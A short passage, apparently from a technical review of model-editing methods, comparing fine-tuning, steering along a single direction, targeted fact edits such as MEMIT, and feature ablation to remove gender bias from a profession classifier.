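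Fine-tuning suits a lasting change for which there are good examples. With only 72 positive texts per concept, AxBench's fine-tuning methods on average beat every method that steers with a single direction. But Mueller and colleagues warn that fine-tuning all the weights can have unintended effects and may not generalise. A targeted edit may be better for replacing particular facts. Park and Jo found that, in one diffusion model, MEMIT's edits carried over to reworded questions much better than those made by a restricted form of fine-tuning.

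Acting on an internal unit is most useful when the available examples can't be used to train the desired change. In the experiment with professors and nurses, a classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0% accuracy in Pythia and 95.0% in Gemma, almost exactly what Marks and colleagues achieved by ablating features and retraining. Anyone with balanced data could therefore skip the autoencoder. The biased data gave no basis for fine-tuning the classifier to use profession rather than gender, but people could make that choice by selecting which features to ablate.
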